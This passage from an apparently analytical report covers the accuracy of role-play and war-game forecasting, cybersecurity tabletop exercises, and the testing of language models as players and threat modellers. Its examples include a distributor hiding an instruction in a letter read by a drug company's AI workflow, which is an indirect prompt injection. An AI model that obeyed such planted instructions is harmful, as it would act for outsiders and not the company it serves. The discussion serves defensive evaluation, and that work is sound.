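Even where role play works well, a single game can mislead. In the steel dispute, 10 of 17 groups reached the decision that the real board had made. A sponsor who had commissioned only one of those games would have had a 41% chance of getting the wrong answer, and nothing in the game would have shown that it was wrong. With 17 games, the 95% confidence interval for the share of correct outcomes still runs from about 33% to 82%.

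Repeating a game reduces the effect of chance but doesn't correct a mistake that the groups share. Only 29% of the groups acting out the artists' dispute reached the real outcome, and the most common decision was a different one. Running a hundred more games would probably have made a sponsor more confident in the wrong prediction. The predicted decision was similar to the real one, though, so the sponsor would not have been completely unprepared.

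The result also depends on who the players are and what roles they are given. Green cites a 1961 experiment in which people made different forecasts from the same numbers depending on whether they were called cost analysts or sales analysts. In a war game about a hospital's AI, a player introduced as a disgruntled technician may look for ways to alter images, while one introduced as a professional criminal may look for something to sell. Both could be playing sensibly, so the hospital needs to run both games unless it has a good reason to expect one attacker more than the other.

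Green's role plays needed no umpire, because the outcome was whatever the group decided. A war game about AI needs an umpire to rule on whether each attack works. If players behave like the real parties in 62% of games, and the umpire gets each of three technical rulings right 90% of the time, the whole game would be right only 45% of the time, assuming these are all independent. Testing the attacks on a copy of the system would remove much of the error in the rulings, but the error in how the players behave would remain.

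The person who writes the scenario can influence the result. Neutral observers wrote the descriptions of Green's disputes, whereas a company that commissions a war game usually supplies its own. It may leave out a weak supplier because the contract is about to expire or because nobody wants to discuss it. Designers can also skew a scenario unintentionally. In *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education*, Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues (2026) observed that designers who relied on intuition instead of finding out what participants needed tended to cover topics that interested the designers themselves. Incident reports and conversations with the people who do the work produced better starting points.

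A game can be worth playing even if it forecasts badly. In the drone game, the decoy attack was useful because the defenders had not thought of it, whether or not any intruder would choose it. Green deliberately did not assess how well role play produces ideas, so the accuracy figures are not evidence for or against using it for that purpose.

### What predicts success in a crisis exercise

Organisers of tabletop exercises usually want to know whether participants would cope with a real incident, but the closest measurements so far are of whether they cope with the exercise. *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers, Švábenský and colleagues, 2026) analysed 76 learners in 23 teams in the Czech Republic and Estonia. The teams played incident responders and had up to 18 tasks, such as blocking a suspicious address or writing a report. Software recorded their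 actions and emails to simulated colleagues.

The researchers first tested whether teams did better when their emails matched the kind of thinking a task required. For example, a task might require judging whether to notify the authorities, while the team's emails only asked for access logs. Each step of mismatch on a three-point scale reduced the odds of completing the task by 35%, so a team with a 70% chance of success would drop to about 60%. The effect was real but small, explaining only about 4% of the variation in results.

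A statistical model that used the full text of the emails and the activity logs did much better, with an AUC of 0.80 on teams that were not in its training data. This means the model would score a randomly chosen completed task higher than a randomly chosen uncompleted one 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

An organiser could use such a model to spot a struggling team and send help. It is less useful for deciding in advance who should handle a crisis, since it needs emails and logs from the exercise. The participants were mainly students, and the outcome was whether they completed scripted tasks. A compliance team that did well in an exercise about a manipulated payment model might still fail to notice a real manipulation, because in the exercise participants receive a message that something is wrong.

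Vykopal and colleagues have used the format much more, running 25 exercises with 743 participants between 2024 and 2026. They observed more engagement and better collaboration. Their lessons come from participants' questionnaires and discussions among eight instructors. These are good sources on how to run an exercise, but they don't measure whether anyone later handled an incident better.

### Language models as players and analysts

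Language models could make both methods much cheaper. A company could run a war game a hundred times overnight, or ask for a new threat model whenever it changed its workflow. But it would need to know whether the models behave like the people they replace.

*AgentBnB* (Anwar and Liu, 2025) describes a test of language models as defenders in *Backdoors & Breaches*, a card game about responding to a cyberattack. Four hidden cards represent the stages of the attack, and the players try to uncover them by choosing investigative procedures and rolling a 20-sided die. In earlier research called AutoBnB, teams made up only of language models uncovered the whole attack in up to 36% of games.

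That figure is hard to interpret without human teams playing under the same rules. In Anwar and Liu's version, a basic roll succeeds only on 11 or higher, a 50% chance, so even a player who always chose the right procedure would often fail. The models are also out of date, and current ones may do considerably better. A better score would still come from choosing among a fixed set of cards, whereas a defender of the drug company's workflow would first have to notice that the letter was an attack.

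Anwar and Liu built a version of the card game in which one person plays with model teammates, and four graduate students tried it. The students were more inclined to reuse this version than the physical cards. A knowledge quiz was too easy to show whether they learned anything. The researchers had instructed the model teammates to put teaching ahead of winning. That is sensible in a classroom, but it makes the teammates' play poor evidence of how real defenders would act.

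Other developers use models to write the exercise. Vykopal and colleagues describe a platform by Watkins and others that uses AI agents and MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue to generate new events in response to participants' decisions. Its developers had proposed how to evaluate it but had not yet done so. A system that generates scenarios from a catalogue of known attacks may also leave out attacks without a precedent, as threat intelligence for banks tends to do.

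None of these projects measures how well a model's threat list agrees with an expert's, or which threats it misses. The STRIDE study offers a design for such a test, but scoring a language model against the study's list of correct threats would overstate the model's ability. A model that had learned the published catalogue could reproduce nearly all of it and achieve close to 100% recall, even if it could not foresee any new attacks.

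A fairer test would use a fictional workflow in which the organisers had planted weaknesses that appear in no catalogue. For example, they could let a note from one patient's file reach the prompt for another patient. Several AI models and several human teams would each write a threat model, and specialists would grade these without knowing who or what had written them. The organisers should count the threats that only the AI models found and those that only the people found. An AI model that found 60% of the planted weaknesses would add nothing if the company's human team found the same 60%, but one that found only 30% could be well worth using if the people had missed most of those.

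For war games, the equivalent test would give models the same roles and instructions as human players and compare the full range of their decisions, since comparing only averages could miss an important difference. For example, half of the human players in the distributor's role might hide an instruction in the letter and half might throw the letter away, while the model hides an instruction every time. A hundred games with the model would then give the company a very consistent result and no warning that the letter might never arrive.
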